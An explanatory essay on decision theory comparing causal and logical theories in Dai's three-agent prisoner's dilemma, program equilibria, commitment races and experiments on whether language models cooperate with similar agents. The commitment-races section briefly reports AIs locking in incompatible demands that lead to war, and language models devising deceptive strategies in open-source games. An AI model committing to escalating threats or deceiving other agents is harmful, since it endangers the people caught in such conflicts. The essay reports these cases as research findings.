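Hiding the move can also destroy trust. In the paper's main example, Alice may lend Bob's robot $100,000. Each side gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates, and the robot keeps the whole loan if it defects. If Alice can pay a small fee to learn the robot's exact move, there is an equilibrium in which both sides profit on average. But if she can learn only how often it cooperates, Bob does better by lowering that rate to five-sixths, where she expects only to break even on the loan. She can't recover the fee, so she doesn't pay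 it, and without the check she refuses to lend.

### Computing the correlation away

In another of Dai's cases, extra computing power hurts both players. Two similar but not identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Seeing the move would normally remove any correlation between their choices, but a UDT agent doesn't update on what it sees, so the correlation remains.

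Suppose the second player is powerful enough to compute the first player's move from its code. An agent using UDT doesn't update on its observations, but it does update on the results of its own calculations. Once the second player has worked out the first player's move, its own choice gives it no further evidence about that move, so it defects. The first player expects this and defects too. It doesn't need to simulate its opponent, because it can reason in general terms that a stronger player will do the calculation.

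Nesov objected that the first player's move might itself depend on the second's, in which case the calculation would produce a rule rather than a move. Dai answered that the second player could keep simulating until the first ran out of time and had to output something. When Nesov asked why the second player would want to provoke mutual defection, Dai said it had no choice, because in his formulation a separate part of the agent works out the logical consequences of each option, and the agent doesn't control how much that part calculates. Refusing to simulate anyone wouldn't work either, because the agent would then lose at rock-paper-scissors.

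The calculation does harm because it is informative, like the forecasts of Oesterheld's postal worker. A second player could avoid this by committing, before it calculates, to copy whatever move it finds. The first player would then get 5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both would cooperate. This would work only if the second player adopted the policy before learning too much and the first player knew that it had.

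### A piece of cardboard marked "D"

Yudkowsky did not think a defector was rational just because it exploited the advantage of moving first. A program that defects whatever anyone else does is in effect a piece of cardboard marked "D", and each of Omega's agents has some chance of playing against it. If that chance is low enough, the agents may go on cooperating and the cardboard will beat them, but this doesn't make it smarter than they are. The cardboard moves first because nothing about it depends on anyone else, which is also why it can't adapt to any other problem.

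He was careful with this argument because a card marked "take only box B" does better than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. He said that it matters who writes the card and why they choose those words. You write "D" because you expect Omega's agents to cooperate when they read it. Your choice therefore depends on their response, and you beg the question if you assume that your choice comes first.

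Dai answered that a CDT agent expecting Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself to avoid losing, but a TDT agent apparently wouldn't rewrite itself to win his game. He asked whether that wasn't worse, and whether you would rather be reflectively consistent or win if you had to choose.

The comparison makes CDT look better than it is, because CDT recommends the rewrite only to agents who are warned before the prediction. But Yudkowsky's question about the card's author doesn't settle the matter either, since it shows only that you rely on a prediction about Omega's agents, not that the prediction is wrong. He concluded that the real gap was in his own theory, which had no account of logical order.

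### Programs that read each other

Game theorists get around this gap by analyzing the designers' choices instead of the agents'. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a *program game*, in which two designers each submit a program to play for them. Each program reads the other's code and then makes its move. Since the designers choose without seeing each other's submissions, we can look for ordinary Nash equilibria between them. A pair of programs that forms such an equilibrium is called a *program equilibrium*.

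The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both designers submit it, each gets 5. A designer who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1.

CliqueBot is fragile because any difference in the code leads to mutual defection. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each invented a version in the 1980s. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so even the two originals would have defected against each other.

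Running the opponent's program and copying its move seems more sensible, but if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever reaches a move. Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot avoids this by cooperating outright 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulating the opponent and copying its move. When two of these programs meet, each starts a chain of 99 nested simulations on average. The chain ends when one program cooperates without simulating, and every program above it then copies that move. With the payoffs used here, a program that always defects would average only 1.05 against εGroundedFairBot.

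### Cooperation by proof

LaVictoire and colleagues use proofs instead of simulations. Their FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb shows that they cooperate. It states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. The argument goes as follows:

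1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S is provable, then each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates. Each therefore cooperates, so S is true.
3. The formal system can prove step 2 from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S, so both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate.

The two programs can be written in different languages and can even search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems. A FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the FairBot's formal system proves only true statements.

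FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 5 when it could have had 6. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. LaVictoire and colleagues defend this by arguing that if a cold virus could have mutated and put you in the hospital but didn't, you wouldn't feel obliged to repay it by infecting your friends.

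These results are easiest to prove for agents that can always tell whether a statement is provable, but they also hold for programs that search through enough proofs. In practice, though, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Simulation doesn't have this problem, but it breaks down with three or more players. If every program simulates two others, new simulations start faster than random stopping can end them. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared source of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go.

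*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyzes games in which both agents watch a simulation of their own game before they play. A single simulation doesn't help them cooperate, because agents who have watched it know that they are real and can safely defect. But if the simulated agents also watch simulations, and each attempt to start one has some probability of failing, no agent can tell whether it is real. The situation is then equivalent to an infinitely repeated game.

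Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent who sees no simulation is real with probability *f* and is otherwise being simulated. Mutual cooperation gives each real agent 5. If the agent defects and is real, it gets 6. If it defects and is simulated, the real agents see the defection, defect in response and get 1 each. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when 5 ≥ 6*f* + 1(1 − *f*), which holds when *f* is at most four-fifths. The simulation device also allows worse equilibria, including some in which one agent extorts an unfair share from the other.

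### Why this doesn't settle the three-agent game

FairBot and the other programs above respond to the particular opponent they face, but Omega's agents don't know which opponent they face, so they can only respond to the whole pool of programs.

Program games also treat the designers as the rational players. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that this sidesteps the question that divides the four theories, how the agent itself should reason. Cooperation by reading code doesn't depend on the answer. As *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) points out, even CDT agents can cooperate by conditioning their moves on each other's code.

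We could still turn Dai's game into a program game by having three designers each submit a program that reads the whole pool and then plays blind. Suppose all three submit a program that cooperates only if the other two are identical to it. Each gets 5, and anyone who switches gets at most 1. Now suppose instead that two designers submit a program that cooperates if *at least one* of the others is identical to it. The third does best to submit a defector, and the other two would lose by switching, just as when two of three submitters submit TDT agents. Both arrangements are equilibria, so we have the same two outcomes as before and still can't choose between them.

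### Commitment races

When moving first is an advantage, agents may hurry to commit before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo (2019) named this problem in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. It affects agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their situation came about. Such an agent gives in to any credible threat it knows of, so each wants to commit before it learns of anyone else's commitment. As in Dai's logical order, "first" depends on how much each agent has learned about the others by the time it commits, not on clock time.

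If both drivers in chicken throw out their steering wheels, they crash. Kokotajlo also imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies severely. Their standards for dividing things fairly differ slightly, so when they meet years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and their commitments force them into war.

Yudkowsky replied that only agents who give in to every apparent commitment are caught in races to commit first. Suppose two players must agree on how to divide $10, or both get nothing, and one player thinks $5 each is fair. If the other demands $6, the first accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns the other player slightly less than $5 on average, however early they committed to it. Omega's agents could similarly deter a submitter by punishing defectors slightly more than one time in five.

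Kokotajlo agreed that a rational agent would probably do something like this, but was not confident that the first powerful AIs would. Dai was unsure whether a good solution existed even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had described only properties that a solution should have.

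Yudkowsky's answer works best against someone who will lower an unprofitable demand. If the other player committed to $6 without considering how people like him would respond, both players get nothing about one time in six. If each believes that $6 is a fair share for itself, they may fail to agree even though neither wants to exploit the other. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that updatelessness doesn't remove agents' incentive to make their own choices depend less on everyone else's.

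Better means of commitment could ease this problem or worsen it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls credible commitments "dual-use" because they help agents trust one another but also make extortion and brinkmanship easier. AI agents may be able to make such commitments by showing each other their code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that played with their code visible to each other, and found deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that several AIs could lock in incompatible demands.

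The agenda's title refers to safe Pareto improvements, which are a way of limiting the damage. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines one as a change to the players' programs that never leaves any player worse off, whatever the original programs were, and sometimes leaves someone better off. For example, the programs could keep their original demands but agree to replace a crash with an outcome both prefer. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) applies the same idea to replacing one game with another.

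In Dai's game, the crash happens when you send a defector and Omega's agents punish you, and everyone gets 1. A safe Pareto improvement could replace this outcome with a better one, but it couldn't determine which of the two equilibria is played, because you prefer 6 to 5 and Omega's agents prefer 5 to 2.5. The replacement would have to give you less than 5, or the threat would no longer deter you from sending a defector.

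## Whether losing to a lone defector counts against a theory

If Omega's agents tolerate your defector, it gets 6 and they average 2.5. Supporters of TDT and its successors recommend these theories partly because agents who follow them win, so they need to explain this result. They usually argue that the game is not a fair test.

### What makes a test fair

No theory can win every game, because Omega could single out any algorithm and pay $1,000,000 to everyone except the agents that run it. Causal theorists similarly think that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people.

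Yudkowsky answered that Newcomb's problem is decision-determined, meaning that an agent's payoffs depend only on what it decides or would decide. An agent that takes only box B gets the million whether it does so out of superstition or because it follows FDT, so a two-boxer could have gotten it too. But if Omega punishes agents for using a particular algorithm, an agent that uses it can't help itself by deciding differently.

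Even if everyone who made the same choice has had the same result so far, that doesn't prove that a problem is decision-determined. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Vaccine A makes everybody sick for a week. Vaccine B makes people with one gene sick for a month and people with another gene sick for a day. If only people with the first gene have ever tried B, everyone who chose B was sick for a month. But the payoffs still depend on genes, and people with the second gene would be foolish to choose A if they knew this.

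By this standard, Nozick's original problem is not quite fair, because his predictor leaves box B empty for people who decide by tossing a coin. The chewing gum case isn't fair either. People who avoid gum live longer on average, but mostly because they lack the gene, so their longer lives are not evidence that they reason well.

The problems that are fair to CDT form a narrower class, which Yudkowsky calls *action-determined*. Their payoffs depend only on what the agent does, not on anyone's forecast of it. He argued that no agent can do better than a CDT agent on these problems. They also belong to the wider decision-determined class, since an agent's action shows what it decided. This suggests that an agent would lose nothing by giving up CDT for a theory that wins on the wider class. Dai's game threatens that argument because it seems fair to a CDT agent, yet the CDT agent comes out ahead.

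### Is the three-agent game fair?

Yudkowsky replied to Dai in 2009 that the game probably falls outside the class. A TDT agent responds to how your agent's decision depends on its own, not just to what your agent does, so defecting seems to earn a CDT agent 6 but a TDT agent only 1.

Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2016, when he discussed the tournament with 99 cooperators and one defector. The cooperators follow logical decision theory (LDT), his name for the family that includes TDT, FDT and UDT. He compares the tournament to a case in which an LDT agent and a CDT agent find a $20 bill in the street. Two days ago, Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output in this situation is to pick up the money. The LDT agent leaves the bill, and the CDT agent takes it, pointing out that Omega has already gone and that anyone could have had the $20.

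The CDT agent thinks this is a fair test because it believes either agent would gain $20 by the same act. The LDT agent thinks Omega severely penalizes one algorithm's choice but not the other's. The anti-Newcomb problem, in which Omega simulates a UDT agent no matter who is playing, has the same structure.

Whether Dai's game is fair depends on whether we compare acts or decisions. If one TDT agent in a pool of three defected because of a malfunction, it would get 6, just as a CDT agent would. The same physical move has the same payoff for everyone. The payoff would differ only if we supposed that TDT itself gave a different output, and a causal theorist rejects that comparison. So the charge of unfairness explains why a TDT agent cooperates, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept TDT's reasoning.

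Yudkowsky also noticed that the comparison is unfair in a simpler way, because the defector plays only against LDT agents, while each LDT agent might meet the defector. A fair comparison would put each theory in the same seat against the same opponents. In Dai's game, a TDT agent in your seat would get 5 and a defector would get 6. So only 1 point of the 3.5-point gap between 6 and 2.5 is due to the defector's program, and the rest is due to the agents having different opponents.

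The submitter's problem is easier to judge. It is decision-determined if Omega chose its agents without regard to you, and neither CDT nor TDT loses, since both recommend submitting the defector. But even if the game is unfair to the player, a TDT submitter still wouldn't send an agent that runs TDT.

Yudkowsky eventually conceded that the $20 example technically refutes the general claim that LDT agents get rich on a strictly wider class of fair problems than CDT agents do. He also granted that the tournament seems fairly natural, whereas nobody expects to meet an Omega that bombs orphanages.

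Jaime Sevilla Molina, commenting on Yudkowsky's discussion, denied that the LDT agents lose. With the payoffs used here, each LDT agent gets 490 from its 99 games by cooperating (98 × 5 + 0). If they all defected, each would get 99. They would want to defect only if their aim were to score at least as much as the CDT agent. Sevilla Molina is right that this is a different aim from getting the highest score they can, though a causal theorist would reply that an LDT agent could have scored 589 by defecting alone.

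### A mutant among cooperators

The mutant child mentioned earlier, whom nobody could deter, comes from a comment by Vladimir Slepnev in the 2009 discussion. He imagined two parallel universes, each with a large population of TDT agents. Alice is born in one and Bob in the other. Alice runs TDT, but a random mutation makes Bob run CDT. Both play many prisoner's dilemmas with neighbors who can't distinguish them from anyone else. With our payoffs, Alice gets 5 a game and Bob gets 6. Slepnev asked what would keep the number of Bobs small.

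If agents have offspring in proportion to their payoffs, nothing does. Let *s* be the share of the population that runs TDT, and suppose that the rest defect. As long as the TDT agents cooperate, the averages are:

- TDT agents: 5*s*
- defectors: 6*s* + (1 − *s*) = 5*s* + 1

While the TDT agents cooperate, the defectors get 1 more than they do, so the defectors' share grows until *s* falls to one-fifth. The TDT agents then stop cooperating, and neither kind has an advantage. Everyone now gets 1, down from 5 at the start.

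Dai later told a similar story in which everyone in a group of TDT agents knows that one of them has mutated and now runs CDT, but nobody knows which. The others keep cooperating, so the mutant does better than they do. Dai said the mutant should be careful not to become a TDT agent, delegate its decisions to a TDT program or become correlated with the others by accident. His point was that a CDT agent doesn't always have a reason to become more like a UDT agent, even without an Omega that punishes UDT, and that this weakens one of the main arguments for UDT. He didn't conclude that CDT is the right theory.

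One reader replied that the mutant wins because it can decide differently from the rest of the population, not because it runs CDT. Others suggested that it wins by hiding what it is. Dai objected that the mutant doesn't trick anyone, since the other agents all know there is a CDT agent in the group and how likely they are to meet it. That is true, but like the defector in Dai's game, the mutant still has to go unrecognized to win.

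Yudkowsky supports the first reply with an imagined agent called LDT-Prime, whose algorithm differs slightly from the other LDT agents', so it doesn't see its choice as linked to theirs. It defects in the tournament and gets as much as the CDT agent would. It also takes only box B in Newcomb's problem, where it does better than CDT. This seems a good answer to anyone who takes the tournament as evidence for CDT in particular.

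But LDT-Prime creates a difficulty for LDT. Dai pointed out that supporters of UDT hope UDT agents will cooperate despite small differences in code. If only exact copies cooperated, the theory would have little practical use. So if a slight change makes LDT-Prime independent, we should ask why the other 99 agents, who would presumably also differ slightly in practice, still cooperate. The change must affect how LDT-Prime reasons about this particular game.

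An ordinary LDT agent also can't gain by deciding to become LDT-Prime, because the others would have the same motive and would switch too. Someone else has to make an LDT-Prime agent, or one has to arise by chance, as Bob did.

TDT agents could deny Bob his advantage by all defecting, and another commenter suggested that they would do so if his lead might eventually let him take over the world. In a blind game, this would lower Bob's payoff from 6 to 1, but it would also lower everyone else's from about 5 to 1. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much the agents care about what happens after the game.

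### Three players who can see each other's code

In 2011 a LessWrong contributor called orthonormal published a game in which TDT agents know who the defectors are and still lose ground to them. Omega repeatedly draws three agents at random from a large population, wipes their memories and gives each the source code of the other two. Each then privately cooperates or defects. An agent that cooperates gives three children to each of the other two, while an agent that defects gives itself two children. The children run the same theory as their parent and join the population, but the parent doesn't return to it. Each agent cares only about how many children it has.

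A TDT agent cooperates if at least one of the other two runs TDT. If exactly one does, they each get 3 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. The number of children depends on the company:

| The other two | A TDT agent gets | A defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| two TDT agents | 6 | 8 |
| one TDT agent and one defector | 3 | 2 |
| two defectors | 2 | 2 |

The defector's 8 consists of the 2 it gives itself and 3 from each of the TDT agents. They know it will defect, but they can't give children to each other without giving the defector the same number.

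Let *x* be the share of TDT agents, and suppose everyone else defects. The average number of children is:

- TDT agents: 6*x*² + 3 × 2*x*(1 − *x*) + 2(1 − *x*)² = 2 + 2*x* + 2*x*²
- defectors: 8*x*² + 2(1 − *x*²) = 2 + 6*x*²

TDT agents and defectors average the same number of children when *x* is one-half. Below that, TDT agents have more, because a defector rarely meets two TDT agents at once, and above it, defectors have more. The population therefore settles at half and half, where everyone averages 3.5 children, compared with 6 in a population of only TDT agents.

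Other payoffs can make the result much worse. If a cooperator gives 201 children to each of the others and a defector gives itself 200, the population settles at 100 defectors for every TDT agent.

CliqueBots do better than either type. In this game, a CliqueBot cooperates only if both other players are CliqueBots. It gets 6 when it meets two of its own kind, and 8 when it meets two TDT agents, because it defects and they cooperate. If *y* is the share of CliqueBots, they average 2 + 6*x*² + 4*y*², which is 4*y*² more than the defectors average. As the defectors disappear, the CliqueBots also overtake the TDT agents. In a population of only those two types, a CliqueBot averages at least 0.875 more children than a TDT agent, whatever the proportions.

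A TDT agent thus seems to lose to a very simple program, even though the TDT agent can read everyone's code and Omega treats all the agents alike. In *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, posted a few days later, orthonormal explained that the puzzle relied on a trick. The agents' goal was to maximize the number of their own children, but their success was measured over many generations. A TDT agent that lets a defector benefit gets 3 children instead of 2, which serves its goal. Several readers had already noticed this. One said that counting defectors against TDT agents treats the game as zero-sum, whereas the point of a prisoner's dilemma is that both sides can gain together.

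Agents that cared about their distant descendants would instead cooperate only if both other players ran TDT. When two of them met a defector, each would have one child fewer than before, but the defector would have six fewer. Against a population of defectors, these agents would average 2 + 4*x*² children and the defectors would average 2, so the defectors would gradually disappear.

This takes a few generations to pay off. Suppose a large population starts out half TDT agents and half defectors, and each generation plays once. The number of descendants in each generation per original TDT agent is:

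| Generation | If TDT agents tolerate one defector | If they cooperate only with two other TDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 150 | 203 |

An agent that cared only about its great-grandchildren would still do slightly better if its lineage tolerated defectors. Likewise, *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* warns that the strict rule may not benefit agents that expect Omega to stop soon or that discount the future heavily.

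Far-sighted TDT agents also have at least an even chance against CliqueBots, and an advantage if some of the population always cooperates. Two TDT agents and an unconditional cooperator all cooperate, so each gets 6. Two CliqueBots matched with an unconditional cooperator defect and get 5 each. Still, no program can win in every population. One reader imagined two rival kinds of CliqueBot, each cooperating only with its own kind. Whichever kind fills a population, its members get 6 and any newcomer gets 2.

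This solution doesn't carry over to Dai's game, where the rewards are paperclips and staples, which don't reproduce. orthonormal acknowledges in a footnote to the second post that if Omega handed out something the agents valued for its own sake instead of children, tolerating defectors would be the best policy in the long run too. Omega's agents also couldn't adopt the strict rule without defecting against each other, because they don't know which opponent they are facing.

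### Simulated populations

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), Noah Topper simulated populations of FDT and CDT agents in which the more successful agents spread. FDT did well in all three games he simulated, but how much this shows depends on the assumptions behind each game.

The first is the transparent-box problem. Topper started with 3,000 agents, half FDT and half CDT, and a predictor that was right 99 percent of the time. FDT quickly took over. It also took over a population that started with only CDT agents, once mutation had produced the first few FDT agents. When Topper chose the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly became dominant in three of six runs. This confirms the arithmetic for transparent boxes, which the causal theorist never disputed.

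In another game, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78 percent FDT and 22 percent CDT. But Topper's CDT agents left other CDT agents out of their forecasts, though CDT doesn't require this. In the first round, with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers, the FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right, while the CDT agents guessed 23.68. If the CDT agents had forecast one another's guesses correctly, both groups would have guessed 20 and tied.

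The prisoner's dilemma is closest to Slepnev's question. Topper's payoffs were 7 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, 10 for a lone defector and 1 for its victim. The 10,000 agents began as equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and defectors, with the defectors standing in for CDT. Before each game, every agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90 percent of the time. FDT agents cooperated only when the signal was "FDT". In each generation, Topper paired the agents at random 100 times. Topper then copied 1 percent of them, favoring high scorers, and removed 1 percent, favoring low scorers. Another 0.1 percent had their type changed at random.

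In the first generation, the expected payoffs were 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. FDT agents came to dominate the population. They also did so over six sets of random payoffs. When defectors started with a majority of about nine to one, FDT agents still came to dominate, but needed mutation to start spreading. When the signal was right 60 percent of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than the defectors, but at about 65 percent they eventually took over.

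Topper concludes that defectors cannot invade a population of FDT agents. This holds in this design because the signal exposes them. Let *p* be the signal's accuracy. In a population of FDT agents that cooperate when the signal reads "FDT", each agent averages 4 + 3*p*, while a lone defector averages 7 − 3*p*. When *p* is 0.9, the averages are 6.7 and 4.3. The defector would do better only if *p* were below one-half, and then Topper's FDT agents would defect as well.

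Slepnev's Bob gives off no signal. Suppose nobody in Topper's game received one, and a share *s* of the population ran FDT while the rest defected. All the FDT agents would have the same information, so they would cooperate when *s* was above one-half. They would then average 1 + 6*s* and the defectors 4 + 6*s*, so the defectors would spread until they made up half the population and cooperation stopped. Topper's program would not have shown this, because it treats two FDT agents as linked only if they receive the same signal. The paper admits that this is odd, since it makes FDT agents defect after a false signal even when everyone runs FDT and they all know it.

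## How far the choices of real agents are correlated

Topper's program contained a rule for deciding when two agents' choices were linked. For real agents, researchers have to find out whether a link exists. An experiment may show that two agents' choices vary together, or only that the agents believe they do. Neither finding would settle whether the agents should cooperate because of the correlation, since a CDT agent defects even against a partner it knows to be an exact copy.

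### People who don't know the other's move

In *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had 80 Princeton students play a long series of one-shot games on a computer, each game against a different opponent. Some were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected, while a lone defector got 85 and the cooperator 25. Each dilemma came up three times, scattered among the other games. The student did not know the opponent's move in one version and had already learned it in the other two.

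| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing | 37% |

About a quarter of the time, a student defected in both informed versions but cooperated in the uninformed one. Kindness doesn't explain this well, because a kind player has more reason to cooperate after learning that the opponent cooperated.

An EDT agent could behave exactly this way. Once it knows the opponent's move, its own move is no longer evidence about what the opponent chose. Before that, a weak correlation is enough to make cooperating better. If the opponent matches the agent's move with probability *p* and otherwise defects, cooperating is better when *p* is above 0.10. If the opponent otherwise cooperates, *p* has to be above 0.18.

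Shafir and Tversky didn't think the students had reasoned like this. They suggested "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome although they don't really believe they can. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because it didn't vary how similar the opponents were. It also doesn't show that the students' choices were correlated. If 37 percent of people cooperate, two strangers choosing independently will make the same move 53 percent of the time.

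Forty students also faced a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A held 20 points, and box B held either 250 or nothing, depending on what a program had supposedly predicted from the student's earlier choices. The students read in the instructions that 92 percent of people who took only box B had found the points, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. By these figures, one-boxers average 230 points and two-boxers 62.5. Sixty-five percent of the students took only box B, the choice with the higher average, but this doesn't show whether they saw the prediction as a sign of their choice, as a product of the same reasoning, or as something they could still affect.

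In the most recent PhilPapers survey of philosophers, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020, 39 percent of respondents accepted or leaned toward taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31 percent toward taking one. The rest gave other answers or none. In a 2013 survey of over a thousand users of LessWrong, a forum where many of the writers on TDT and UDT publish, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing.

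These surveys record opinions about an imaginary case, but they give some evidence about correlation. A LessWrong user who takes one box can expect another user to do the same, mostly because she knows the other person reads LessWrong. She would expect the other user to take one box even if she took both herself. As with Sobel's stranger, agreement is easy to predict, and her own choice adds little to the prediction.

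### Telling language models that they are alike

Language models make better subjects for this question, because an experimenter can run the same model twice and describe each player to the other in the same words. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four social dilemmas without such a description, and all six models always defected when the game lasted one round.

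Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) then added a similarity score in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They told each of nine models to maximize its own points in a prisoner's dilemma, and gave it a score, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. They defined this as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem, and told the model that the other agent could also see the score. The model answered with a probability for each move, and the researchers collected ten answers for every condition.

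The payoffs were 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 to a lone defector against 0 to the cooperator. The models reacted in different ways:

| Model | Behavior as the stated score rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | from always defecting to always cooperating; all reach full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
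| GPT 5.4 mini | always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperation peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls back to zero |
| GPT-4o, an older model | mixes both moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

The six models that switched seem to have done so for selfish reasons. Another language model read their written reasoning and checked it for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was important throughout, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of the reasoning. (What a model writes before it answers may not be what determines the answer, but here the two fit together well.)

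The models also had to interpret "60 percent similar". Most assumed that the other agent would match their choice 60 percent of the time and otherwise defect, which with these payoffs makes cooperation worthwhile above 50 percent. A few assumed that it would otherwise make the opposite choice, which raises the threshold to 75 percent. A switch to cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent doesn't clearly favor either reading.

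A model can accept that the other agent is similar and still defect, as GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Told that the other agent was 100 percent similar, GPT 5.4 mini reasoned that defection was dominant for both players, so both would defect. This is the causal theorist's answer to Hofstadter. Haiku gave the same answer at 100 percent, but at 80 percent it sometimes calculated an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated. It apparently switched from causal to evidential reasoning when the similarity score was lower, though a consistent evidential reasoner would have more reason to cooperate at 100 percent than at 80.

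The wording also mattered. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of *difference*, Haiku always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent when told only that someone had computed a score and that it was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues chose the models partly for their low cost, so stronger models may be more consistent. Gemini became more consistent when it reasoned for longer, and its switch between defection and cooperation became very sharp.

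### The similarity equilibrium

To describe what most of the models were doing, Kundu and colleagues define a new kind of equilibrium for symmetric games. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers changing its strategy assumes that nobody else will change. In a *similarity equilibrium*, the player assumes that each of the others will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keep its current strategy. Everyone playing the same strategy is an equilibrium if, on this assumption, no player expects to gain by changing.

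When *b* is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, every player changes together, so the players must be using whichever shared strategy is best for all of them. For the values between, take the payoffs 5, 0, 6 and 1:

- If both players defect, each gets 1. Switching to cooperation is worth 5*b* + 0(1 − *b*) = 5*b*, so it looks profitable when *b* is above 1/5.
- If both cooperate, each gets 5. Switching to defection is worth 1*b* + 6(1 − *b*) = 6 − 5*b*, so it looks profitable when *b* is below 1/5.

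Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when *b* is above 1/5, and mutual defection is the only one when *b* is below 1/5. At exactly 1/5, any mixture of the two moves is an equilibrium if both players use it. An EDT agent uses the same threshold when the other player either matches its move or acts independently.

Kundu and colleagues tested these payoffs. The models should have begun to cooperate at much lower scores than in the original game, where the threshold was 1/2. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma did, cooperating almost all the time from scores of 10 to 30 percent, while GPT 5.4 mini went on defecting. Multiplying all the original payoffs by 3 or by 10, which leaves the threshold at 1/2, made little difference. This is good evidence that Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma were weighing the payoffs against the score, and not cooperating simply because the other agent was described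 as similar.

The switch is this abrupt only because a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. If a lone defector got 12 instead of 6, the equilibrium would change gradually. Both players would always defect up to *b* = 1/11, cooperate half the time at *b* = 1/2, and five times in six at *b* = 1, as the exact copies did in the earlier example with these payoffs.

Some games have no similarity equilibrium for values of *b* between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues give an example with three moves arranged in a circle, a little like rock-paper-scissors, where switching to the next move always looks profitable. They offer similarity equilibrium as a description of how models behave and leave open whether an ideally rational agent would follow it. A causal theorist would say that *b* should be zero whenever one player's change of move does not cause the other's.

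### More than two players

With *n* players, the others may not all change together. If each of them joins a change independently with probability *b*, the chance that all of them do is *b*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Let *R* be the difference between the highest and the lowest payoff a player can get in the game. Kundu and colleagues prove that in any similarity equilibrium, and for any alternative strategy that everyone might have shared:

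equilibrium payoff ≥ payoff if everyone used the alternative − *R*(1 − *b*<sup>*n*−1</sup>)

The proof is short. If a player switches to the alternative, then with probability *b*<sup>*n*−1</sup> everyone joins and the player gets the full shared payoff. Otherwise the player's payoff falls short of that by at most *R*. Since no player can gain by switching from the equilibrium, its payoff must be at least the average payoff from switching.

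For the prisoner's dilemma used here, *R* is 6. If *b* is 0.95, each of two players in equilibrium is guaranteed at least 5 − 6 × 0.05 = 4.7. In a ten-player game with the same best shared payoff and range, the guarantee falls to about 2.8, because the chance that all nine others join is 63 percent.

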